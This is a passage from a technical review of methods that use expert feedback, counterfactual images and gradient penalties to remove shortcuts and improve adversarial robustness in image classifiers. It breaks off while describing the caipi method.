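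Experts are not asked what the altered picture now shows. A picture that now shows a truck could be a useful example of a truck, but the procedure discards it. This happened to about half of the images in the larger of the experiments below.

### The accuracy-robustness area

To compare networks, Woods and colleagues plot each one's accuracy against the largest alteration an attacker may make. The curve starts at the network's ordinary accuracy and falls as this limit rises. The accuracy-robustness area is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, which ignores the input. The size of an alteration is its root-mean-squared error, where 0 means no change and 1 means turning an all-black image white.

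If the curve falls in a roughly straight line, the area is close to that of a triangle:

$$\text{area} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,S\,(A - A_0)$$

$A$ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, $A_0$ is the naive classifier's accuracy, and $S$ is the size of alteration at which the network's accuracy falls to $A_0$. For example, an adversarially trained network from Aleksander Madry's group had 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Guessing gives 10%, and the network's accuracy fell to that level at an alteration size of about 0.03. The formula gives ½ × 0.03 × (0.909 − 0.1) = 0.0121, and the measured area was 0.0124.

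The measure doesn't require anyone to choose a limit for the attacker, but it also counts resistance to alterations that anyone could see. The most robust network that Woods and colleagues trained had an area of 0.0197, well above the 0.0124 of Madry's network. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 68.4%, and it outperformed Madry's network only for alterations larger than about 0.013. They note that people generally can't tell a picture altered by that much from the original. Madry's network was therefore usually better against imperceptible attacks, despite its smaller area.

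The area also depends on how good the attack is, because a weak attack misses small alterations that would have worked. Woods and colleagues used only their own attack, which follows the network's gradients, and did not try any that work without gradients. A penalty that flattens gradients could make such an attack less effective without making the network safer. They chose the smooth activation function partly to keep the gradients easy to follow, but their areas may still be somewhat too high.

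### Two experiments with judged images

For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Woods and colleagues used a network with the gradient penalty and twice the usual width. One annotator judged 730 altered pictures and another judged 2,107. The first retrained network used only the first annotator's answers, which added 448 pictures to the 50,000 in the training set. The second used both annotators' answers, which added 1,331. The table shows these networks below others from the same paper.

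| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0013 |
| Weak gradient penalty | 92.4% | 0.0039 |
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 0.0107 |
| Penalty and adversarial training | 68.4% | 0.0197 |
| Penalty, double width | 82.5% | 0.0129 |
| The same, with 448 judged pictures | 82.7% | 0.0128 |
| The same, with 1,331 judged pictures | 82.6% | 0.0133 |

Retraining on the 448 pictures did not change the area, but retraining on the 1,331 pictures raised it by about 3%, or 0.0004. This increase is probably real, because the area varied with a standard deviation of about 0.0001 when Woods and colleagues trained similar networks several times. Automatic methods achieved much larger increases. Adversarial training increased the area of an ordinary network eightfold, and a weak penalty tripled it without reducing accuracy.

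The annotators also often disagreed, giving the same answer for only 72 (68%) of the 106 pictures that both judged. The first annotator marked 61% of the pictures as unchanged, while only about 44% of the pictures added for the second experiment got that answer. The annotators may have had different thresholds for calling a picture unchanged. If so, some pictures in the training set had labels that the other annotator would have rejected.

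The experiment on lung X-rays had a much larger effect. Woods and colleagues used the same X-rays as in their heatmap test, 199 for training and 48 for testing. An annotator judged altered versions of 150 training images and marked 46 as unchanged. Adding these 46 raised the area from 0.00057 to 0.00095, a factor of 1.7. To check that the gain did not just come from having more data, they trained another network on 46 of the 150 images, chosen regardless of the annotator's answer. Its area was 0.00049, slightly below the original.

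This is the most direct evidence that a person's judgement of altered images can make a network more robust to attack, but it is weak. The areas come from only 48 test images, and Woods and colleagues concede that noise may have inflated the gain. They report one network per condition and do not give the networks' accuracy on unaltered X-rays. Since the area rises with ordinary accuracy as well as with resistance to attack, part of the gain could have come from finding nodules better. Even the improved network had a smaller area than an undefended CIFAR-10 network, though areas on different tasks aren't strictly comparable.

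The comparison with 46 arbitrary images shows that adding images with doubtful labels doesn't help, but it doesn't show that a person is needed to pick the good ones. The annotator had accepted fewer than a third of the 150 images, so an arbitrary selection of 46 would contain about 14 accepted images and 32 doubtful or rejected ones. The images marked "unchanged" may mostly have been those with the smallest alterations, which a program could have picked out. Training a network on the 46 least altered images would have settled this, but the paper does not include that test.

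It is also doubtful that this feedback came from experts. The paper credits the annotations to Woods and Chen, both from a department of electrical and computer engineering, and mentions no radiologist. Woods and colleagues say that chest X-rays are notoriously difficult to read. A radiologist might have given better answers and produced a larger gain, but we can't tell from this experiment.

A later post from Galois, a technology company, is based on a talk from November 2021 and lists Woods as its contact. It calls the method's loss of accuracy on unaltered images "significant". It also says there is no direct way to teach such a network, beyond a small amount of learning from annotations or more varied training data.

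### Robustness to attack in 2026

These areas are now mainly of historical interest because researchers test differently. They usually limit how much an attack can change each picture and report robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they can run. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 steps out of 255 for each colour value. The usual test is AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable.

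Under that limit, the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) correctly classify 27% to 64% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 82% to 94% of unaltered ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with robust accuracy from 43.21% to 70.69%. The ranges may differ because the two papers selected different models. Even good models still misclassify roughly a third of these pictures after changes that are hard to see. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the models in *VanillaBench* correctly classify 16% to 54% of altered pictures.

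Making a model robust still lowers its accuracy, though by less than it did for Woods and colleagues. *VanillaBench* reports that robust CIFAR-10 models are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same design. The exception is at the $L_2$ limit of 0.5, where some robust models match or beat the ordinary reference model. On the scale Woods and colleagues used, that limit is about 0.009.

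Woods and colleagues suggested that combining judged images with adversarial training might produce larger gains, but did not try it. Their work therefore doesn't show whether a few thousand human judgements would add anything to a model that already has strong automatic defences.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

To find out whether a chemical harms reproduction, pathologists count the follicles, the structures that contain the eggs, in microscope images of rat ovaries. They have to distinguish primordial follicles, which have a single ring of granulosa cells around the egg, from growing follicles, which have more. Because counting by hand is slow, Bender and colleagues, including two researchers from the chemical company BASF, began developing their method with a network that counts follicles automatically.

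The network was accurate, but heatmaps did not show it using the rings of cells, and they didn't reveal what it used instead. Counterfactuals did. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the program made it bigger and left the cells alone. Growing follicles usually are bigger, so size was a shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, give the numbers for a dataset of 1,507 follicles:

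| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A rule based only on size would be right for 1,235 of the 1,507, or 82%. It would misclassify large primordial follicles and small growing ones.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation corrects the network, called the student, with the help of a teacher, who may be a person or a program.

1. Take an image and choose a class other than its own as the target.
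2. Alter the image until the student assigns it to the target class.
3. Ask the teacher whether the alteration changed the feature that really defines the class. If it did, the image is a true counterfactual. If it changed only something irrelevant, the image is a false one.
4. Give a false counterfactual its original label and add it to the training data.
5. Retrain the student, and repeat with new counterfactuals.

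An enlarged primordial follicle is a false counterfactual. Adding it to the training data with the label "primordial" gives the student another large primordial follicle, which its earlier data rarely included. Enough of these examples remove the correlation between size and label.

The second step has the same problem that Woods and colleagues faced, which is that the quickest way to change a network's decision is to add invisible static. They solved it by making the network smoother, which also made it less accurate. Bender and colleagues instead restrict the search with a generative model, a second network that has learned what realistic images look like, so that the program can make only realistic changes. The expert therefore judges the model that the developers want to use. In the 2025 version, the program also follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the student, which provides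 some of the benefit of smoothing without changing the student itself.

The papers differ in how they handle true counterfactuals. The 2023 paper adds them to the training data under their new label. The text of the 2025 paper says to do the same, but its algorithm adds only the false ones. The paper's rules for one of the artificial teachers match the algorithm, so the experiments probably left the true ones out. Delzer and Bender explicitly discard them because they tend to land in groups that are already large. For example, a network that relies on size won't change its decision because a follicle has gained a ring of cells, so an altered follicle that does have an extra ring is probably larger as well, and the dataset already has 459 large growing follicles.

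The method can create examples of a group that is missing from the training data. In tests on artificial data, it still worked when the shortcut matched the label in every training image. Methods that give more weight to rare cases cannot help there, because there are no rare cases to weight. The skin archive, for example, has no photographs of cancers with patches. In principle, the program could alter a photograph of a cancer until the classifier labeled it harmless, probably by adding a patch, and a dermatologist would then confirm that it still showed a cancer.

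### Who or what plays the teacher

Experts see each image beside its counterfactual and press one of two buttons to judge the counterfactual. Bender and colleagues also built a version that groups counterfactuals with similar alterations on a map. The expert draws a box around a group that changes the wrong thing and rejects the whole group at once. This is much faster, but it relies on the program to group the alterations correctly.

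Most of the experiments instead use an oracle, a network trained on data without the shortcut. This makes large experiments easier to run and repeat, but Bender and colleagues point out that a developer who had such data would train on it directly. Another artificial teacher compares the altered pixels with a mask of the relevant region and accepts the counterfactual if most of the change falls inside the mask.

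In 2025, Bender and colleagues compared a human teacher, an oracle, a mask and a teacher that answered at random on an artificial task called Squares. The network must classify a small square as dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. The first three teachers all improved the network, the oracle most. The random teacher reduced the network's accuracy to chance, which shows that wrong answers do harm but not whether the extra images would help without a teacher. The researchers tested this more directly on a harder version of Squares, using the same generative model to vary the training images without any feedback. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 54.9%, whereas the full method reached 94.5%.

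### Feedback accuracy

Developers normally stop training when accuracy on a held-out validation set stops rising. That doesn't work here, because the validation set contains the shortcut too, and a network that stops using the shortcut may look worse. Bender and colleagues therefore use feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true:

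$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals accepted as true}}{\text{counterfactuals judged}}$$

For instance, if the teacher accepts 60 of 200 counterfactuals before retraining and 150 afterwards, feedback accuracy has risen from 30% to 75%. The student's predictions now change more often for reasons that the teacher agrees with. The developers keep whichever version of the student scores highest.

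Bender and colleagues tested feedback accuracy in 2023 on a network trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They made the photographs of blond people brighter, so that brightness predicted the label perfectly. As they corrected the network, feedback accuracy rose along with accuracy on photographs without this shortcut, while validation accuracy fell. On images of colorectal cancer tissue, where the shortcut was the strength of a stain, feedback accuracy peaked at the same point as true accuracy, but validation accuracy did not.

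Feedback accuracy depends on the expert's judgment, though. If she doesn't notice a shortcut, or thinks it is a real sign of disease, she will accept counterfactuals that use it, and the score will be high. Measuring feedback accuracy also takes more of her time, since she has to judge a new batch of validation counterfactuals after every round.

### Results by dataset

The 2025 experiments use five datasets, including Squares and the follicles. Two others consist of celebrity photographs. In one, the network detects smiles and the shortcut is the opacity of a copyright tag. In the other, it detects blond hair and the shortcut is the person's sex. The fifth, Camelyon17, consists of tissue images that may contain breast cancer, and the shortcut is each hospital's typical colouring. Every dataset except the follicles had 1,000 images and a very strong shortcut.

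The figures are accuracies averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut. The last column shows the best result among five other correction methods. Some of these reweight rare groups, and others remove the shortcut from the network's internal features.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Corrected | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
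| Blond hair | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

The method came first on four of the five datasets, although Bender and colleagues gave most of the competing methods, but not this one, information about which images contained the shortcut. However, it had access to an oracle with the correct answers, so it was at less of a disadvantage than they suggest.

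None of the figures in the table seems to come from human feedback. In the 2025 paper, a person acted as teacher only in the comparison on Squares. In the 2023 paper, people judged counterfactuals in two experiments, the test with brightened photographs of blond people and the follicle application. In the first, human teachers did about as well as the oracle. The second used three rounds of 100 counterfactuals each. Before the feedback, the program only changed the size when turning a growing follicle into a primordial one. Afterwards, it tried to remove granulosa cells. This result is encouraging, but the paper gives no accuracy figure for it. The paper describes the feedback as the team's own and doesn't specify whether a pathologist gave it.

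So the evidence that human teachers can match artificial ones comes from judging hair colour and the brightness of a square. Anyone can do that, so we learn little about pathologists from it. For most of their datasets, Delzer and Bender made four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, so their oracle judged about 4,000. At the nine seconds per judgement assumed earlier, an expert would need ten hours to do the same, compared with 45 minutes for the 300 follicle judgements.

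The results also depend heavily on the program that makes the counterfactuals. When Bender and colleagues replaced theirs with three older ones, accuracy on Camelyon17 after correction was 48.4%, 50.8% and 55.3%. Two of these results were worse than without correction, and the third was no better. On Squares, two of the three programs brought no improvement. Experts can't help much if the alterations they see don't show what the network relies on.

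Gains were smaller for a network already trained on tissue images. On Camelyon17, the method added 23 points to a network trained from scratch. With UNI, a large model of this kind, it added 4.6 points when only the final layer was trained and 2.7 when the whole model was.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (April 2026) compared the method with four others on nine datasets. These were the follicle dataset and two versions of each of the other four datasets, one with the shortcut linked to both labels and one with it linked to a single label. An oracle was the teacher throughout. The method had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two.

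The method failed on the remaining dataset, the one-sided version of Camelyon17, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy dropped from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the counterfactuals but could not work out what was wrong, because they did not know enough about tissue images to tell a good alteration from a bad one. A pathologist might have been able to, which is a reason to involve experts even when an oracle does the routine judging.

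Worst-group accuracy was still low on the two-sided version of Camelyon17. The corrected network's average accuracy was 78.7%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 45.9%. That was up from 9.2% before the correction, but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Despite its title, the study is not an independent check, because both of its authors also worked on the 2025 paper and Bender is the first author of both earlier papers. For the five datasets in the 2025 table, the study's corrected accuracies match the table's to the decimal, so they probably come from the same runs.

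Some of the figures for comparison did change. The uncorrected follicle network's accuracy is now given as 72.5% instead of 65.9%. The follicle figure for deep feature reweighting, a simple method that retrains only the last layer on equal numbers from each group, went from 73.3% to 82.7%. Counterfactual knowledge distillation is now 1.2 points ahead of reweighting on a test set of about 150 images, but reweighting has the better worst-group accuracy, 70.8% against 66.7%. Reweighting takes much less work, and it may therefore be just as good on the only dataset here with a natural, unmodified shortcut, if someone has labelled which follicles are large.

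The other main drawback that Delzer and Bender report is that making the counterfactuals required more computing than any other method in the study. They tested only tasks with two classes, and with more classes the program would need counterfactuals for many more pairs.

### Attacks and shortcuts

In both methods, experts judge whether an altered image keeps its original label, and the network is then trained on the images that do. The questions "Is this still a cat?" and "has the feature that matters changed?" are nearly equivalent ways to establish this. The methods differ in which alterations they look for. Woods and colleagues tested their networks under attack but did not measure accuracy with the shortcut removed, while Bender and colleagues measured that accuracy but did not test their networks under attack.

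There is little reason to expect counterfactual knowledge distillation to protect against attacks. Its generative model is meant to exclude the unnatural patterns that attackers use, so the student never trains on them.

The method of Woods and colleagues might do more against shortcuts than they claimed. When they altered pictures to make a robust ImageNet network see a great white shark, the program mainly added water, because most of the shark photographs in the training data are largely water. The network had learned this shortcut even though it had been trained to have smooth scores. If the program added water to a photograph of a dog until the network was confident that it showed a shark, an annotator would press "unchanged". The network would then train on a dog surrounded by water, which Bender and colleagues would call a false counterfactual. Woods and colleagues collected almost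 3,000 judgements of this kind on CIFAR-10 and X-ray images, but they did not check whether the retrained networks relied any less on backgrounds.

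## Penalising the model for using features experts marked irrelevant

Developers can also use an expert's mask directly in training, without altering any photographs. Ross and colleagues add to the loss a penalty that grows with the model's sensitivity to pixels an expert has marked irrelevant. If a dermatologist masks the coloured patches, a skin classifier that relies on them has a higher loss, even when all its answers are correct.

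### The loss

The loss has three terms:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\log \hat y_{n,t_n} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

Here $x_{nd}$ is the $d$-th number in input $n$, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives class $k$ for that input, and $t_n$ is the correct class. $A$ is the mask, which is 1 where the expert marked a feature irrelevant and 0 elsewhere.

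The first term is the ordinary task loss, and the last is standard weight decay, which keeps the parameters $\theta_i$ small. Only the middle term uses the expert's feedback. The derivative in it measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if one pixel changed slightly, and multiplying by $A_{nd}$ keeps only the derivatives for the marked pixels. An image without a mask adds nothing to this term, so experts don't have to mark every image.

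The penalty uses the derivative of the log probabilities summed over all classes, which Ross and colleagues found slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone. The sum also keeps the penalty strong when the model is confident. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives "harmless" a probability of $p$. The derivative of the sum with respect to the model's score for "harmless" minus its score for "malignant" is $1-2p$, or −0.98 when $p$ is 0.99. If the lesion is harmless, the derivative of the task loss is only −0.01. A penalty on the gradient of the task loss would therefore nearly vanish when a patch next to a harmless lesion leads the model to classify the lesion correctly and confidently.

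Ross and colleagues penalised the model for being sensitive to pixels marked irrelevant. They decided against rewarding sensitivity to relevant pixels because that sensitivity should be small when a case is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They also decided against deleting the marked pixels because an expert's mask may be imprecise.

### Choosing the weight, and the cost of training

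The weight $\lambda_1$ determines how much the expert's marks count relative to the task loss. Validation accuracy is again a poor guide for choosing it if the validation images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the weighted penalty is about equal to the task loss. For example, if the task loss is 100 and the unweighted penalty is 0.1, $\lambda_1$ should be about 1,000, the value they used in most experiments. In their tests, setting $\lambda_1$ ten times too high or too low made little difference. If it is far too high, the task loss hardly affects training and the model does no better than guessing.

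The penalty makes training slower because reducing it requires calculating how the input gradient changes with each parameter, which means differentiating a derivative. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this technique, called double backpropagation, in the early 1990s. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained networks with a similar penalty in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, and each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in ordinary training.

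Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid the second differentiation. They move the input a small distance $h$ in the direction $v$ in which the loss $\ell$ rises fastest, and measure the increase:

$$\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x)\rVert_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{\ell(x+hv)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

This was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks.

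### The decoy digits

The original test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues put a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so a 3 had a shade of 180. In the test images, the shade was random.

A small network with two hidden layers classified 96% of the test digits correctly when trained and tested without the squares. With the squares, its accuracy was 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When Ross and colleagues masked the square in every training image and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to about 96%.

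This shows that the penalty can remove a known shortcut if the masks are perfect. But no expert was involved, since the researchers had placed the squares themselves. They also found a way to do without these masks. They trained a network, marked the pixels to which it was most sensitive, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. The second network already reached 96%. Repeating this gives a series of networks that rely on different things, and an expert could choose among them by looking at their explanations. However, the process has to stop at the right time, because some later networks began using the squares again.

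Ross and colleagues estimated how many masks the penalty needs on a simpler task, with images of 5 by 5 pixels. A network could tell the two classes apart by whether the four corners had the same colour, or by whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. To make them switch to the other rule, the researchers had to mask the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them. At the COCO rate for drawing masks, an expert would need 22 hours to mask 1,000 images and a little over an hour to mask 50.

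In that task, both rules were valid. With real data, a network that can no longer use one shortcut may switch to another that nobody has masked. *MiMu* (2025) cites research in which reducing one shortcut made models rely more on others. Experts may therefore need to inspect the retrained model's explanations and mark them again.

### Variants

Later methods also add a penalty but apply it to a different kind of explanation. Rieger and colleagues express the general form of the loss as the task loss plus an explanation error, which measures how far the model's explanation is from the one the user supplied. In principle, any explanation method works if a program can compute the gradient of its output with respect to the model's parameters.

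In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) penalise sensitivity to the network's last convolutional layer instead of to the pixels. Grad-CAM computes its heatmaps from the same gradients, so the penalty applies at the level of detail that the expert sees. Small errors in the expert's outline matter less on this coarse grid, but the penalty can't separate a patch from a lesion if both fall in the same grid cell.

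In 2021, Xiaoting Shao and colleagues replaced input gradients with influence functions. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples had been slightly different. The penalty therefore covers both what the model learns from the marked features and how it responds to them. It takes more computation because the estimate involves second derivatives with respect to the parameters.

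Rieger and colleagues use contextual decomposition, which W. James Murdoch and colleagues proposed in 2018. It splits each layer's output into a part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part that comes from everything else, and follows both parts through to the final score. The penalty applies to the part from the chosen pixels. Calculating this part takes only a forward pass, so training doesn't require second derivatives. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) points out that the method can also penalise interactions, so an expert could accept two features separately but forbid the model to rely on their combination.

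HINT, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues describe in *Taking a HINT* (2019), trains a model to rely more on regions that people consider relevant, an approach that Ross and colleagues rejected. Schramowski and colleagues recommend it only when the user is confident about what a correct explanation looks like. Experts often find it easier to say that a calibration chart is irrelevant than to mark everything that matters in a lesion.

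### Diseased sugar beet

Schramowski and colleagues tested their Grad-CAM variant on a real scientific problem, recognising sugar beet leaves infected with *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spot. They sprayed plants with spores, cut discs from the leaves 9, 14 and 19 days later, and laid the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly. They photographed these discs and discs from healthy plants with an ordinary colour camera and a hyperspectral one, which records many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light.

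The hyperspectral network distinguished infected from healthy leaves with 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. This accuracy was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network was recognising infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar did reflect light differently under infected leaves, so it was a real sign of infection in this laboratory, but it would be useless in a field.

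A plant physiologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background is never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers simulated the rest of the interaction by turning this rule into a mask for every image, then retrained the networks. After retraining, the hyperspectral network's heatmaps lay entirely on the leaf, often on the spots.

To test the network without the shortcut, the researchers replaced the background of the test images with a uniform average, taken either from the backgrounds of the training images or from the whole images.

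| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction raised accuracy by 6 points in one test and 32 in the other, so the gain depends heavily on what replaces the agar. An unfamiliar background may cause errors unrelated to the shortcut, as unfamiliar patches seem to have done in the experiments by Nauta and colleagues. The corrected network also seems to have kept using the background to some extent. If it had ignored the background completely, its accuracy should have stayed at 95% when the background was replaced.

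The correction was less successful for the ordinary colour photographs. Accuracy dropped from 89% to 87%, and none of the penalty settings the researchers tried made the network fully ignore the background. They suggest that colour photographs contain too little information about the leaf itself for the network to do without the background. The hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that an ordinary camera doesn't record.

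### What removing a shortcut does to attacks

None of these experiments involved an attacker. A simple linear classifier shows why we can't assume that the same correction would help against one. Suppose the classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and answers "malignant" if the total score is positive. An attacker may change every input by up to $e$. As in the linear model that Moayeri and colleagues analysed, this can lower the score by at most $e$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest $e$ that flips the decision is therefore

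$$e^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Now suppose that the second input is a shortcut and that the developers remove it by setting its weight to zero.

| Inputs | Weights | $e^*$ with the shortcut | $e^*$ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | (1, 10) | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1/1 = 1 |
| (0.1, 1) | (10, 1) | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

In both rows, the two inputs contribute equally to the score. In the first row, the shortcut is a faint signal with a large weight, such as a slight tint across a photograph. An attacker can easily reverse it, so removing it makes the classifier more than five times as hard to fool. In the second row, the shortcut is a strong signal with a small weight, such as a brightly coloured patch. Removing it leaves the classifier dependent on a faint signal that is easier to reverse than the shortcut.

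So removing a shortcut can either raise or lower adversarial robustness. Retraining the second classifier would not help, because enlarging its remaining weight would raise the score and the sum of the weights by the same factor. A real network has many more features and might find a better one. But experts can only mark shortcuts they see, so the ones they mark are probably more often like the patch than like the tint.

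Finlay and Oberman derive a similar rule for neural networks. An attack of size $e$ is certain to fail if

$$\frac{m - c(e)}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell\rVert} \ge e$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the network is right, $c(e)$ is an allowance for how far the loss can curve away from a straight line within that distance, and the denominator is the size of the input gradient. If the attacker can change every pixel by up to $e$, that size is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An expert's mask reduces only the marked part of this sum. It may also reduce the margin, because the network loses a feature that helped it on the training data.

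### Penalising every gradient, without an expert

The rule suggests penalising the whole gradient, which doesn't require an expert. Ross and Doshi-Velez did this with small networks that recognise digits, house numbers and letters, penalising the squared gradient of the task loss over all pixels. Woods and colleagues later smoothed their networks with a similar penalty.

Ross and Doshi-Velez mainly used attacks that change every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that most increases the network's error. Networks trained with the penalty strongly resisted images altered to fool other networks. Adversarial training, which used changes of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, sometimes did slightly better against changes up to that size, but the penalty generally did better against larger ones. However, the comparison favoured the penalty because the adversarial training also used only one-step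 attacks, which are weaker than the multi-step attacks that Madry and colleagues train on.

The result was less favourable when the attacker had access to the network itself. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, reports that networks with the penalty were generally harder to fool than undefended ones, but lost accuracy faster than adversarially trained ones as the attacker's changes grew.

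Ross and Doshi-Velez did not report accuracy for attacks with many steps, because the altered images often looked like the wrong class. Instead, they showed some of the images to 11 people. People chose the attacker's intended digit 16.4% of the time when the image had been altered to fool the network with the penalty, compared with 2.0% when it had been altered to fool an ordinary network. The attacker had to change what the picture seemed to show, which is what a developer would want. But a study this small is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed within a fixed limit.

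In 2019, Finlay and Oberman called the evidence for such penalties "mixed" and said the penalties were not yet competitive with multi-step adversarial training. Some earlier defences based on small gradients had only hidden the gradient from the attacker, leaving the network as easy to fool as before. Finlay and Oberman therefore tested their own version with four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested another version on a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, using AutoAttack. Both versions penalise the sum of the gradient's absolute values (squared in Finlay and Oberman's version), which suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

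| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 (Finlay and Oberman)* | | |
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 1.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| *ImageNet, changes up to 4/255 (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues)* | | |
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.1% |

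The general idea has therefore worked well under stronger attacks, although adversarial training is still better. Both studies trained new networks with different forms of the penalty, so their results don't show that the 2017 networks were robust. On ImageNet, however, the correct answer was among the top five predictions of Finlay and Oberman's best network for only 4% of images under attacks of up to 8/255. This may be partly because the network's penalty was designed for $L_2$ attacks.

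The gradient penalty's success also depends on the network's activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ReLU, a common activation function with a kink, and with GELU, which is smooth. With the gradient penalty, accuracy under attack was 6.8% for the ReLU network and 30.0% for the GELU network. With adversarial training, the two were almost equal, at 31.6% and 32.6%. This may explain some of the earlier disappointing results. The choice of activation function matters for expert masks too, since Heo and colleagues have proved that penalties on local sensitivity need a smooth model. The gradient penalty can still work with ReLU, as it did in Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks. Their shortcut for computing the penalty may have helped, because it measures the loss a small distance away from the image as well as at the image itself.

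Training with the penalty is also faster than adversarial training. For the Swin Transformer, a batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with adversarial training.

### What an expert's mask has to beat

If the mask $A$ contains only ones, the loss of Ross and colleagues becomes essentially the gradient penalty that needs no expert. Ross notes that the only other change is to use the log probability of a single class instead of the sum over classes. A network trained with an expert's mask might therefore resist attacks better just because the mask made part of its gradient smaller, and the penalty that needs no expert can do that to the whole gradient.

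Programs can also decide where a model should be sensitive. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) uses a computed saliency map to choose which gradients to penalise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to concentrate its gradients on the edges in each image, without penalising their size, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 35.0%. This suggests that changing where a network is sensitive can itself make attacks harder, which is encouraging for expert masks. But the guidance came from an edge detector, which takes almost no computation to run.

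A fair test of an expert's mask would compare it with a random mask of the same area and a mask of all ones, using the best penalty weight for each. The developers would then attack all three networks with adversarial examples and test them on cases without the shortcut. Neither Ross and colleagues nor Schramowski and colleagues attacked their corrected networks, and both papers leave adversarial examples to future work.

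Penalising only the features that experts marked irrelevant works better against shortcuts than penalising every input, because a penalty on every input treats a patch and a lesion alike. It may even lead the model to rely more on the patch. In the earlier example, the inputs are 0.1 and 1, and the second is the shortcut. If training minimises the sum of the squared weights while keeping the score fixed, the weights end up proportional to the inputs, so nearly all of the score comes from the shortcut. A strong enough penalty on the shortcut alone reduces its weight to zero.

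Ross and colleagues suggest that masks could also have intermediate values. Developers could then penalise the shortcut heavily and everything else lightly. The middle row of the table uses a mask value of 1 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the genuine feature.

| Penalty applies to | Share of score from the shortcut | $e^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs equally | 99% | 0.92 |
| Both, but mainly the shortcut | 50% | 0.18 |
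| The shortcut only | 0% | 0.10 |

With these inputs, the less the classifier uses the shortcut, the easier it is to attack. The expert's mask protects the classifier best if the shortcut stops working, but worst against an attacker. If the shortcut were the faint input instead, masking it would help in both cases.

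## Training on inputs whose irrelevant parts have been changed

The gradient penalty measures how a network would respond to a tiny change in the marked pixels. Developers can also change those pixels and train the network on the altered images. If a dermatologist marks a patch of a photograph as irrelevant, replacing the patch with noise must leave the diagnosis the same. A program can therefore produce as many altered photographs as training needs, and the dermatologist doesn't have to check them.

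### caipi

Teso and Kersting based caipi on this idea. They named it after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because the method explains its predictions with LIME.

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Pick an unlabelled example that should be informative, such as one on which the model is uncertain.
3. Show the user the example, the model's prediction and a LIME explanation.
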